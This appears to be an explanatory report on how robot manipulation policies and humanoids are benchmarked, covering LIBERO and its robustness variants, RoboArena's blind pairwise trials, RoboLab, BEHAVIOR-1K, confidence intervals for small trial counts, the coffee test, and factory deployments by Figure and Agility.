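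The researchers also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together and prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and flips in each test, but the researchers did not measure how often it succeeded, so the tests show only that it could sometimes handle the cube under these conditions. Oitzman (2021) reported in *OpenAI abandons robotics research* that OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team.

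### How people test vision-language-action models

Many developers now work on policies that can attempt various tasks. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl", and outputs robot movements. To test one on a real robot, a person sets out the objects, gives the instruction, starts the policy, decides whether it succeeded, and resets the scene for the next attempt.

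Where the objects are placed can determine whether a robot succeeds. A policy trained with a bowl in the middle of the table may miss it at the edge. If the tester returns the bowl to the same spot every time, ten attempts mostly measure how reliably the policy handles that one arrangement. Varying the position tests a wider range of arrangements, but a tester who knows which policy is running may unconsciously give easier positions to the one they favour.

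Success rates also depend on how trials are judged. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which two policies had to push a cup. Both picked it up and put it down again, and one then kept grabbing it. A human judge has to decide whether moving the cup by lifting it counts as success. An automatic judge may check only where the objects end up and miss mistakes made along the way. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) shows a robot that completed its task after first putting the wrong object in the bin.

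The same policy can give different results on what seems to be the same robot. Akkaya and colleagues reran an older OpenAI policy for turning a block in a robot hand after modifying the hand and its surroundings. The policy's average fell from 18.8 successful turns in a row to 4.0.

### What nine successes in ten can show

Trials on real robots are slow, so researchers often run only ten or twenty per task. Suppose a robot succeeds in nine out of ten independent attempts. The lowest plausible success rate p, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one at which nine or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

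10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025.

If a robot succeeds in nine of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 56% to nearly 100%. The lower limit is the rate p at which nine or more successes would happen 2.5% of the time, which gives p ≈ 0.56. The upper limit is the rate at which nine or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time, so p¹⁰ = 0.975 and p ≈ 0.997. With 90 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to between 82% and 95%. OpenAI's two completed sequences in ten are compatible with a true rate of 3% to 56%.

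Comparisons between robots are weaker still. If one policy succeeds in nine of ten trials and another in six of ten, that is weak evidence that the first is better. If the two were equally good and had 15 successes between them, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time.

### LIBERO and its near-perfect scores

Simulators make many trials easy to run. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting groceries in a basket, to study how robots transfer knowledge from one task to the next. It has since become the most common benchmark for vision-language-action models. Developers usually train their model further on demonstrations of the tasks, then test it 50 times on each task.

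By 2025, several models succeeded more than 95% of the time on the LIBERO benchmark. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test barely differs from the training. The instruction, objects, background and condition for success are the same, and only the objects' starting positions change, by amounts too small to notice.

Researchers tried larger changes on OpenVLA and on two models from the company Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0.5. In one test, they told the robot to put the salad dressing in the basket but had replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup. The robot put the soup in the basket. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the arm reached for where it usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. Replacing the instruction with random letters made almost no difference to the movement.

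Moving the target object more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units from its usual place reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero. The success rate of π0.5 fell to zero at about 0.4 units. Models also failed when a task combined two things they could already do: putting a bowl on the stove and turning the stove on.

The summary of *LIBERO-PRO* reports that scores fell from above 90% to 0%, which describes the worst cases, mostly new positions and changed tasks. With new positions in one group of tasks, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while the other two models scored zero. The models did better when an object's colour or the wording of an instruction changed, though Zhou and colleagues attribute some of this to the models ignoring the change.

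*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models against seven kinds of change, one at a time. The table shows success rates for four of them.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 85.5% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 4.3% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.8% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 63.3% | 71.8% |
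| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 73.0% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 67.7% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 75.8% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 70.3% | 34.3% |

π0-FAST has the lowest original score of the four but copes best with a new camera viewpoint, so the standard benchmark can put models in the wrong order for anyone who expects the camera to move. Some of these changes are large, however. The camera could end up twice as far away or swing round the scene by tens of degrees, which would not matter in a factory where the camera is bolted in place.

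The good results for reworded instructions are misleading, because the scene in LIBERO is often enough to identify the task and a model can score well without using the words. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in the same scene, models usually still went for the soup. Using blank instructions is the same kind of check as RUIBench's, which removes the information a task is supposed to require.

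### How far the falls show memorisation

These experiments are strong evidence that many models had memorised arrangements and movements. A robot that reaches for an absent bottle is not checking whether the bottle is there. But the models did use camera images rather than just replaying recordings, since success fell to nearly zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera. When only the outside camera was blacked out, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time.

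The falls also reflect the training data. If the bowl is in the same place in every demonstration, a model can fit the demonstrations efficiently by learning that place. Fei and colleagues trained one model on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, and its total score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a new camera viewpoint, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose. The same software generated the variations for training and testing, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with those variations.

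Newer models do better without such training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus for a model trained further only on the original demonstrations, 2.1 percentage points ahead of π0.5. The model scored 96.2% with new starting poses, which most 2025 models had failed to handle. The developers ran the test themselves and acknowledge that new viewpoints and large rearrangements remain difficult. The weaknesses of 2025 were therefore not a permanent limit on this kind of model. The new model's score on the original LIBERO, 98.2%, would hardly have shown the improvement.

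### RoboArena's blind trials

RoboArena, by Atreya and colleagues, let testers at seven universities choose their own scenes and tasks. Conditions had to match only for the two policies in each comparison. Researchers usually try to keep every condition the same in real-world tests, which is hard to do in more than one laboratory.

A tester asks a central server for two policies, and the server picks them at random without revealing their names. The tester arranges some objects, writes an instruction and runs policy A, then restores the scene as closely as possible and runs policy B. The tester gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why. All the laboratories use the same type of robot arm, with a two-fingered gripper and cameras on the wrist and beside the table.

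The first round had 612 comparisons of seven policies. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to turn such results into a ranking. Like the Elo rating in chess, it gives each policy an ability θ and predicts results from the difference between two abilities. Software finds the abilities that best fit all the results. The model treats every comparison as if it took place under the same conditions, but tasks differ in difficulty, and a policy may be good with cups and bad with cloths. If a task is so hard that both policies fail, or so easy that both succeed, the tester's preference is weak evidence of which is better.

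RoboArena therefore sorts comparisons into hidden categories of task. In category t, the chance that policy A succeeds is

q_A,t = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τ_t))),

where τ_t is the difficulty of the category and ψ_A,t is how much better or worse A does there than its general ability suggests. A wins if it succeeds and B fails, so

P(A beats B) = Σ ν_t · q_A,t · (1 − q_B,t),

where ν_t is the share of comparisons in category t. If A succeeds 80% of the time in a category and B 60%, A wins 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of comparisons there and B wins 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. The full method also allows for ties.

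The software infers which category each comparison belongs to. It starts with rough values, estimates how likely each comparison is to belong to each category, adjusts the values to fit, and repeats the last two steps until the values settle. By default it uses 60 categories, so it fits more than 500 numbers to 612 comparisons. A penalty on large values limits overfitting, but policies with similar scores could presumably swap places under different settings.

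### What RoboArena found

To check the ranking, testers also ran the five remaining policies on each task, which made 4,284 runs (612 × 7). The average progress scores from these runs served as the reference. RoboArena's ranking matched this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test that gave each policy 44 attempts at 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

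This supports testing on varied tasks, but the comparison is biased towards RoboArena. RoboArena's ranking and the reference come from the same tasks, scenes and testers, while the conventional test used different ones. A fairer reference would use new tasks in laboratories that had not taken part.

The best policy was π0-FAST-DROID, a version of π0-FAST trained on DROID, a large collection of recordings from real robots. The policies did best at picking up and placing objects, pushing them, and closing drawers. They struggled with tools, cloth, precise alignment and instructions with several steps. π0-FAST-DROID often froze after a mistake or held an object over the right spot without letting go. It also moved when a tester told it to do nothing.

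Testers' preferences and progress scores disagreed in 11% of comparisons, often because two policies made equal progress but one moved more decisively. Preferences are therefore more informative than progress scores, but a policy can rise in the ranking by moving smoothly as well as by finishing more tasks.

### What a ranking cannot say

A ranking can show that one policy is better than another without showing that either is good. In the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same number to every policy's score θ leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the results can determine only the differences between scores.

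If ties are left out, wins and losses between two robot policies don't show how often either one succeeds. When policy A completes 2% of its tasks and policy B completes 1%, A accounts for about 67% of the trials in which only one succeeds. The share is the same when A completes 99% and B completes 98%, even though the first pair is useless and the second might be good enough to sell.

π0-FAST-DROID did well in comparisons that involved folding cloth mainly because it sometimes managed a partial fold while its opponents only poked at the fabric. RoboArena's progress scores do measure something absolute, but testers choose the tasks and may set harder ones as policies improve. An average of 50 next year might therefore reflect better robots than an average of 50 today.

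### Thin samples on the RoboArena leaderboard

RoboArena later opened to outside teams, which earn comparisons for their own policies by testing those of other teams. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered as testers but often didn't finish their assigned evaluations. The leaderboard now marks policies that have few comparisons, including a policy from the Chinese company Spirit that was competing for first place.

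If a policy wins 14 of 20 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate is 46% to 88%. This corresponds to an Elo rating between 30 points below and almost 350 points above that of its average opponent.

Unfinished trials distort win rates more if they are not random. If a policy wins half its comparisons but half of its losses go unrecorded, it appears to win two-thirds. Hiding the policies' names makes it harder to drop losses on purpose, but teams host their own policies, so a team could see when its server was in use. There is no evidence that anyone did this. Publishing how many trials each tester started and abandoned would be a simple precaution.

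### RoboLab, ManipArena and RoboDojo

Three benchmarks from 2026 were designed to combine the low cost of simulation with better evidence about real robots. RoboLab, from the chip company NVIDIA, runs entirely in simulation and has 120 tasks, mostly picking up household objects and putting them in the right place. The main difference from LIBERO is that the policies Yang and colleagues tested had trained only on recordings of real robots, so they could not have memorised the simulated scenes.

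The effect on scores is large. π0.5, which *ΔWAM* puts at about 86% on LIBERO-Plus after training on LIBERO's own demonstrations, completed only 28% of its attempts in RoboLab, the best result at the launch in April. By 13 November, NVIDIA's leaderboard looked very different:

| System | All tasks | Simple | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | 86.0% | 86.8% | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | 57.1% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 50.6% |
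| Lakeside | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% |
| BiMind v0.5 | 49.2% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 32.4% |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 29.7% | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| π0-FAST | 15.5% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 2.9% |
| π0 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

NVIDIA lists the top two as "agentic" language models, which presumably means that a language model plans the task and uses other software to see and move. The best vision-language-action model, BiMind v0.5, is well behind AMP1. Difficulty levels come from a formula that adds the number of steps to a weight for the hardest skill. For several systems, "moderate" tasks were no harder than simple ones.

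AMP1's score of 86% comes from 3,000 attempts, 25 at each of 120 tasks. Chance alone gives the score a margin of error of about 1.2 points for those tasks, but it is a much less precise estimate of success at household tasks in general.

*ManipArena* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests policies on real robots in 20 tasks that require reasoning about objects and space. Some tasks involve moving around as well as working at a table. The benchmark provides 10,812 expert demonstrations, about 540 per task, and changes the conditions in controlled steps. It therefore measures how far a policy can generalize from tasks it has had a chance to learn, whereas RoboLab measures how well a policy handles surroundings it has never trained in. Developers can first try a policy in simulation, using scanned copies of the real scenes.

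RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. The simulated tasks separately test memory, precision, long sequences, unfamiliar conditions and open-ended instructions. For the real tasks, developers connect over the internet to standard robots, and the organisers control how the scene is reset. RoboDojo's own developers have tested 30 policies. Separate results would clearly show if a policy remembers instructions well in simulation but drops things in reality, which a single average would hide.

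The three benchmarks use different tasks and prepare policies differently, so their scores are not comparable.

### Does RoboLab's ranking match the real one?

NVIDIA says that policies rank in RoboLab's simulated tests as they do in the real world, because RoboLab scores correlate strongly with RoboArena's real-world ratings. If that holds for new systems, developers could replace much slow testing with simulation. An earlier household pick-and-place contest at Meta gives some support. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that about 60 teams entered and that the winner in simulation also won on a real robot, although the organisers tried only three entries on the robot.

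The claim is plausible for policies that perform very differently, but less convincing for those that perform similarly. Yang and colleagues' first five policies ranged from 3.4% to 28.0%, and any reasonable test should distinguish the best from the worst. The same article describes DreamZero as one of the top policies in RoboArena, but in RoboLab it scored 25.7%, slightly below the older π0.5. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the order of the two is not reliable.

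RoboLab and RoboArena are not fully independent. Three of RoboLab's developers also worked on RoboArena, and both benchmarks mostly test picking up objects and putting them down. RoboArena's ratings can also be based on few trials. NVIDIA runs RoboLab's simulated tests itself, which makes it hard for outside teams to cheat, but it also enters its own models. One of them led the table earlier in the year, though outside systems have since overtaken it.

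Policies can rank in the same order in simulation and on a real robot but have different success rates. If every policy succeeded half as often on a real robot as in simulation, the correlation would still be perfect, but AMP1's 86% would become 43%. AMP1 is also a different kind of system from the policies in the original comparison, and it uses depth measurements, which may be cleaner in a simulator than from a real camera. NVIDIA could check how well the simulation results carry over by running AMP1 and π0.5 on a real arm in blind trials and reporting how often each one finishes the task, as well as which one wins.

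## Robots in homes and factories

A robot that puts a cup on a plate in nine out of ten trials has done one step of a household job. Tests of whole jobs also require the robot to find what it needs and carry on when something goes wrong, in a place nobody has set up for it.

### The coffee test

The best-known test of this kind comes from Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. Wozniak predicted in 2007 that robots would never be able to make a cup of coffee, according to the investor Gunz (2026). Assembly Magazine reports that he has also challenged inventors to build a robot that can walk into his Silicon Valley house and brew a cup. In the Queensland Brain Institute's description, the robot must enter a house it has not seen before and make coffee, while Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* requires it to do so in any randomly chosen home.

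The versions of Wozniak's coffee test differ in difficulty. If the test takes place in his own kitchen, a developer could map the room and practise on his coffee machine for a year. If it takes place in a house the robot has never seen, the developer could still pick one with wide doors and a machine that needs only a button press. Choosing the house at random prevents both, so that is the version worth using.

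The robot first has to get through the door and move around without knocking anything over. It then has to find the kitchen, which may mean checking other rooms and remembering which ones it has ruled out. The coffee, filters and mugs are probably behind cupboard doors, and the coffee machine may be a model the robot has never seen. The robot has to open a packet, measure out the coffee and pour water without spilling it. It also has to notice problems such as an empty water tank.

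Remote control would be cheating, and so would a floor plan or a helper who sets out the mug and coffee beforehand. A robot that carried its own coffee machine would avoid most of the test. Asking the owner where the filters are seems fair, since a human guest would do the same, but the report should record the question. The developer should report every house the robot tried, because a video of the one success in 30 attempts looks the same as a video of a reliable machine.

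It is harder to decide whether a robot should be allowed to train in other kitchens. Wozniak compared the robot's task with the 20 years a person spends learning. A criticism on Charcoal Design, a personal website, is that he confuses learning with problem-solving, because a visitor can find the kitchen in a strange house in seconds. That is true of the visit itself, but the visitor has already been in hundreds of other kitchens. It seems reasonable to allow a robot similar general experience but forbid practice in the house used for the test.

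Two systems from late 2026 each cover part of the test of making coffee in an unfamiliar home. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid tidied coffee bags and old cartons in a kitchen it had not seen before or been trained for. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose among ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers, and a stored map helped the robot find things that were out of view. The robot in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes pour-over coffee in about four minutes, but it does not have to find the kitchen in an unfamiliar house first. A full test would require one system to do both, and would need to be repeated in many homes. Twenty successes in 20 randomly chosen homes would be good evidence of a success rate above 86%.

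### The model car and the Tong test

The forecasting site Metaculus uses a different physical task in its question on when the first general AI system will appear. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus criteria, requires the system to be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people. The same system must also pass a two-hour Turing test with expert-level questioning, answer exam questions in many fields and solve programming problems.

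Building the model car takes finer handling than the coffee test and requires the robot to follow a long set of instructions. But the robot can do it all at one table, with every part supplied, so the test barely measures how well it copes with unfamiliar surroundings. Robots have started on much simpler models. *The Robots Build Now, Too*, from the robot company Generalist, shows a robot assembling Lego, but the company says it has tested only structures of three bricks.

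A single successful demonstration satisfies the Metaculus condition, and the criteria do not limit the number of attempts. A robot that assembles the car only 5% of the time would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 60 attempts (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The question can also resolve if the developers credibly state that their system meets the criteria. These rules suit a forecasting question, which needs a date, but meeting them would provide little evidence that the robot is reliable.

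Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, object to fixed lists of tasks altogether. If 100 tasks are not enough to make a system general, they ask, why would 101 be? Their proposed test, named after the Chinese word for "general", takes place in a simulated world and defines a task as a pair

T = (φ_initial, φ_target),

where the first term is a set of acceptable starting situations and the second a set of acceptable results. Software can generate new pairs without end. The test grades vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning on five levels each, and adds a separate grade for values. To test values, it sometimes gives the machine no goal. If a cup stands on the edge of a table, for example, the test checks whether the machine moves it to safety unasked.

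Unlike the coffee test and the model car, this tests whether a robot can act without being told, as a useful household robot should when it finds a spill. But an endless supply of tasks does not guarantee variety. If the software builds every room from the same furniture and rules, developers can train their systems on those patterns. Peng and colleagues also accept that testers would have to run a finite sample of tasks, so the usual sampling problem remains. Their platform also supplies built-in models for abilities a system lacks, which would make it hard to tell whether a score reflects the system's abilities or the platform's.

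### BEHAVIOR-1K

BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark from Stanford University, is the most developed attempt to test machines on whole household jobs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected about 2,000 activities from time-use surveys and WikiHow articles, then had 1,461 Americans rate how much they would like a robot to do them, with 50 ratings per activity. Scrubbing the bathroom floor came near the top and playing games near the bottom. The benchmark consists of the 909 highest-rated activities and 91 from an earlier version.

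This samples household work better than letting researchers choose tasks their robots can nearly do. However, it measures which jobs people would like to hand over rather than how often those jobs come up. The annual contest also uses only part of the list, with 50 activities in 2025 and 100 in 2026.

Each activity has a list of conditions that must hold at the end. Suppose a robot has to put four plates in a cupboard and close the door. If it puts away three and leaves the door open, it has met three of five conditions and gets a "Q-score" of 0.6. If an activity has several acceptable outcomes, the software scores the robot against the one it came closest to. The Q-score gives credit for progress, but it weights all conditions equally and does not penalize the robot for breaking a plate.

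Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* gives the 2025 winner, an independent team called Robot Learning Collective, a Q-score of 0.260 on the hidden test and full success in 12.4% of attempts. Five of the 18 entries never completed a task. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 runner-up scored 0.615 and fully completed 41.2% of attempts. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports slightly higher results, 0.641 and 45.4%, but the system's developers ran that test themselves on the public versions of the tasks. Scores can differ between the public and hidden tasks. In 2025 the third-placed team scored 0.194 on the public tasks and 0.159 on the hidden ones.

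The Q-score and the success rate together show how far the failures got. If s is the share of full successes and f the average score of the other attempts, then

Q = s + (1 − s)f.

The value of f was about 0.16 for the 2025 winner and about 0.35 for the 2026 runner-up. The newer system therefore finished more jobs and got further in the ones it failed.

The two years are hard to compare because half of the 2026 tasks were new and the time limit fell from twice the average human time to one and a half times. The fairest comparison comes from the 2025 winners, who entered again and finished ninth. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that their learned policy's score on the original 50 tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371, even with less time.

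The same team tested GPT-6 Astra on 14 of the tasks on which their policy was weak. It averaged 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the policy. Astra had practised each task in other layouts and kept its notes. But the simulator paused while Astra was thinking, and a typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than the simulated events. In a real kitchen, a pan would keep heating during those pauses. The high score is good evidence that a language model can plan these jobs, but not that it could do them at a useful speed.

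BEHAVIOR also allows more preparation than the coffee test. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* supplies 200 demonstrations of every task, all in seven simulated buildings. The "human time" is how long a person took to do the task by operating the simulated robot, nearly six minutes on average. A person using their own hands would presumably be faster. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that allows much less practice. Language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. They practise each task five times and are then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code they wrote.

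### How errors add up

Whole jobs are hard partly because small failure rates multiply. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p and failures are independent, the chance of finishing the job is

P = pⁿ.

A robot with a 95% chance of completing each step of a 20-step job will finish the whole job about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To finish nine jobs in ten, it would need to succeed at 99.5% of its steps.

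This also makes progress on whole jobs look sudden. If the BEHAVIOR tasks all had 20 steps, the 2025 winner's 12.4% would correspond to about 90% per step and the 2026 runner-up's 41.2% to about 96%. That small improvement per step would more than triple the number of finished jobs, but ten trials of a single step would usually fail to detect it.

Recovery from errors changes the calculation. If the robot notices a failed step and puts it right with probability r, the chance of getting past that step becomes

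p + (1 − p)r.

With p at 95% and r at 80%, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole job 82% of the time.

A robot that fails at a step may not recover by simply trying again, because whatever caused the failure is often still there. After the pour-over coffee robot failed at one step in handling the paper filter, the same policy recovered in only 14 of 100 trials. With an added network that took account of what had just happened, it recovered in 94. At a second step, the network raised recoveries from 8 to 82. If the robot had a 95% chance of success at each step of a 20-step job, and recovered from failures at the first step's rates of 14% without the network and 94% with it, it would finish 42% of jobs without the network and 94% with it.

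Some errors, such as smashing a mug, cannot be undone, and others cause trouble later. A robot may pick a dropped object up again but hold it at an angle that makes it impossible to put down properly. Recovery also takes time. Larchenko and colleagues found that many of their BEHAVIOR attempts ended after one failed grasp, and that the human demonstrations contained almost no examples of recovery. They tried having one language model watch for trouble and another take over briefly, but could not attribute any gain to this. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) attributes a significant part of their winning score that year to a much simpler rule, which reopened the gripper when it had closed by accident.

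Failures can also cluster by place. If a robot succeeds at 99% of steps in half of all kitchens and 91% in the other half, its average is still 95%. But it finishes 82% of 20-step jobs in the first group and 15% in the second, or 48% overall. The formula would have predicted 36%, which is too low for the overall rate and much too high for the second group.

### Holson's chores

Videos of robots folding laundry have been popular for several years. The roboticist Benjie Holson argues that they mislead people because basic folding happens to suit current training methods. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, also published by IEEE Spectrum, he set out chores that he thought would need new techniques. He grouped them into five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task.

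Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π models, attempted them within months. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) claims gold in three events and silver in two:

| Event | Hardest task done within the rules | Level | Why the robot missed gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Gold | – |
| Laundry | Turn a sock inside out | Silver | Gripper too wide for a shirt sleeve |
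| Tools | Use a key | Gold | – |
| Fingertips | Pick up mock dog mess with a bag | Silver | Could peel an orange only with a banned tool |
| Wet work | Wash a greasy pan | Gold | – |

The company trained its latest model further on each task, using under nine hours of data for most tasks and about eight for the sock. The resulting policies succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and got 72% of the way through the tasks. A standard vision-language model given the same further training, but no earlier robot training, never succeeded and got 9% of the way. This suggests that skills from other tasks carried over, which is some evidence of generality.

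The result is strong evidence that existing methods could do Holson's chores, and because an outsider chose them, the company could not select tasks that suited its robot. But the medals record the best task completed, and with a 52% success rate, a robot would complete five such chores in a row only about 4% of the time. The company also changed some conditions, such as having the robot pick up the key from a table instead of taking it from a person. A robot that needs a day's worth of new data for each chore is also still some way from one that can work in an unfamiliar house.

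*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports lower results from a rival's test of π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. π0.5 succeeded in 27% of attempts at 12 real tabletop tasks, compared with 58% for the rival's own model. This does not contradict the 52% figure, because a rival ran the test and the tasks were different.

### Home robots and their remote operators

Few of these abilities have reached customers. In a 2026 review, the research group Epoch AI found that robots already deliver food and move goods commercially, but that most tasks involving handling or assembling objects remain largely in the lab. Robot vacuums, the main exception in homes, don't need to handle objects.

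The company 1X put its humanoid robot NEO on sale before it could do household chores alone. When 1X began taking orders in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, it said NEO would do simple things such as opening doors by itself. For a chore NEO did not know, the owner could book a session in which a 1X employee would guide it remotely. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried a NEO before the launch, a person operated it for every task she saw, and it still took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

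A teleoperated robot can still be useful, and the recordings can help train its policy. A video of teleoperation is also good evidence about the robot's hardware, though not about its autonomy. If a person can load the dishwasher by operating the robot, its arms and hands are good enough, and the remaining problem is in the policy. Stern's five minutes suggest that NEO's body or controls were also slow.

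Owners and reviewers would need to know what share of its working time a robot spends under remote control, and for which chores. A count of completed chores would not show this. For example, a robot might finish 100 chores a month, 90 of them with an operator. If faster operators raise the total to 150, with 15 done alone, the company can report 50% more work even though the robot still does only 10% of its chores alone. A count of interventions can also mislead, as miles per intervention can in driving, because a robot given only easy chores will need few interventions.

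### Humanoids in factories and warehouses

Robot performance is easier to measure in factories than in homes because factories already count parts. The most complete data for a humanoid comes from the company Figure, which used its Figure 02 robot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot lifted sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them in a fixture for welding. In November 2025, Figure said the robot had run for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to the production of more than 30,000 cars.

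Figure's target for a full cycle, in which the robot loaded three parts, was 84 seconds. At that speed, 30,000 cycles take 700 hours, so the robot was presumably waiting for the line or working more slowly for the remaining 550 hours. The target for correct placement was above 99% per shift. A ten-hour shift allows about 430 cycles, or nearly 1,300 parts, so a robot could misplace a dozen and still meet that target. Figure also set a target of zero human interventions per shift, but that doesn't show how many occurred. The number of interventions matters more than the number of cars to anyone deciding whether the robot can work unattended.

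These are the company's own figures. Figure's chief executive had spoken of a fleet of robots at the plant, but in April 2025 Fortune reported that, according to BMW, only one robot was working at a time, and that until shortly before then it had practised outside production hours. Figure disputed the article. The later totals fit BMW's description, since one robot could do all of this work in 1,250 hours.

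If the totals are right, they are decent evidence of reliability, since months of lifting expose wear and overheating even better than a long race does. But they are weak evidence of generality, because the rack, parts and fixture stayed much the same. The 90,000th part tested almost nothing that the first thousand had not, except wear. Factory robots, most of which have no legs, have worked for decades while remaining single-purpose and needing near-perfect conditions, as Knuhtsen, Patel and Eliahou Ontiveros (2025) point out in *Robotics Levels of Autonomy*.

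Digit, a humanoid robot from Agility Robotics, moves plastic storage boxes in a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Agility announced in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 of them. The total does not show how many hours this took or how often people helped, and nearly all of the work was one kind of movement.

In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed judging machines by how many paid human jobs they can do, and the Foresight Institute treats the coffee test as a special case of this. By that standard, loading one fixture is a small part of one job. A factory could measure generality by moving the robot to a second station with different parts and recording how much new data and engineering time it needs to meet the same targets. If the first station took a year and the second took two days, that would be stronger evidence of generality than loading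 another 90,000 parts at the first.
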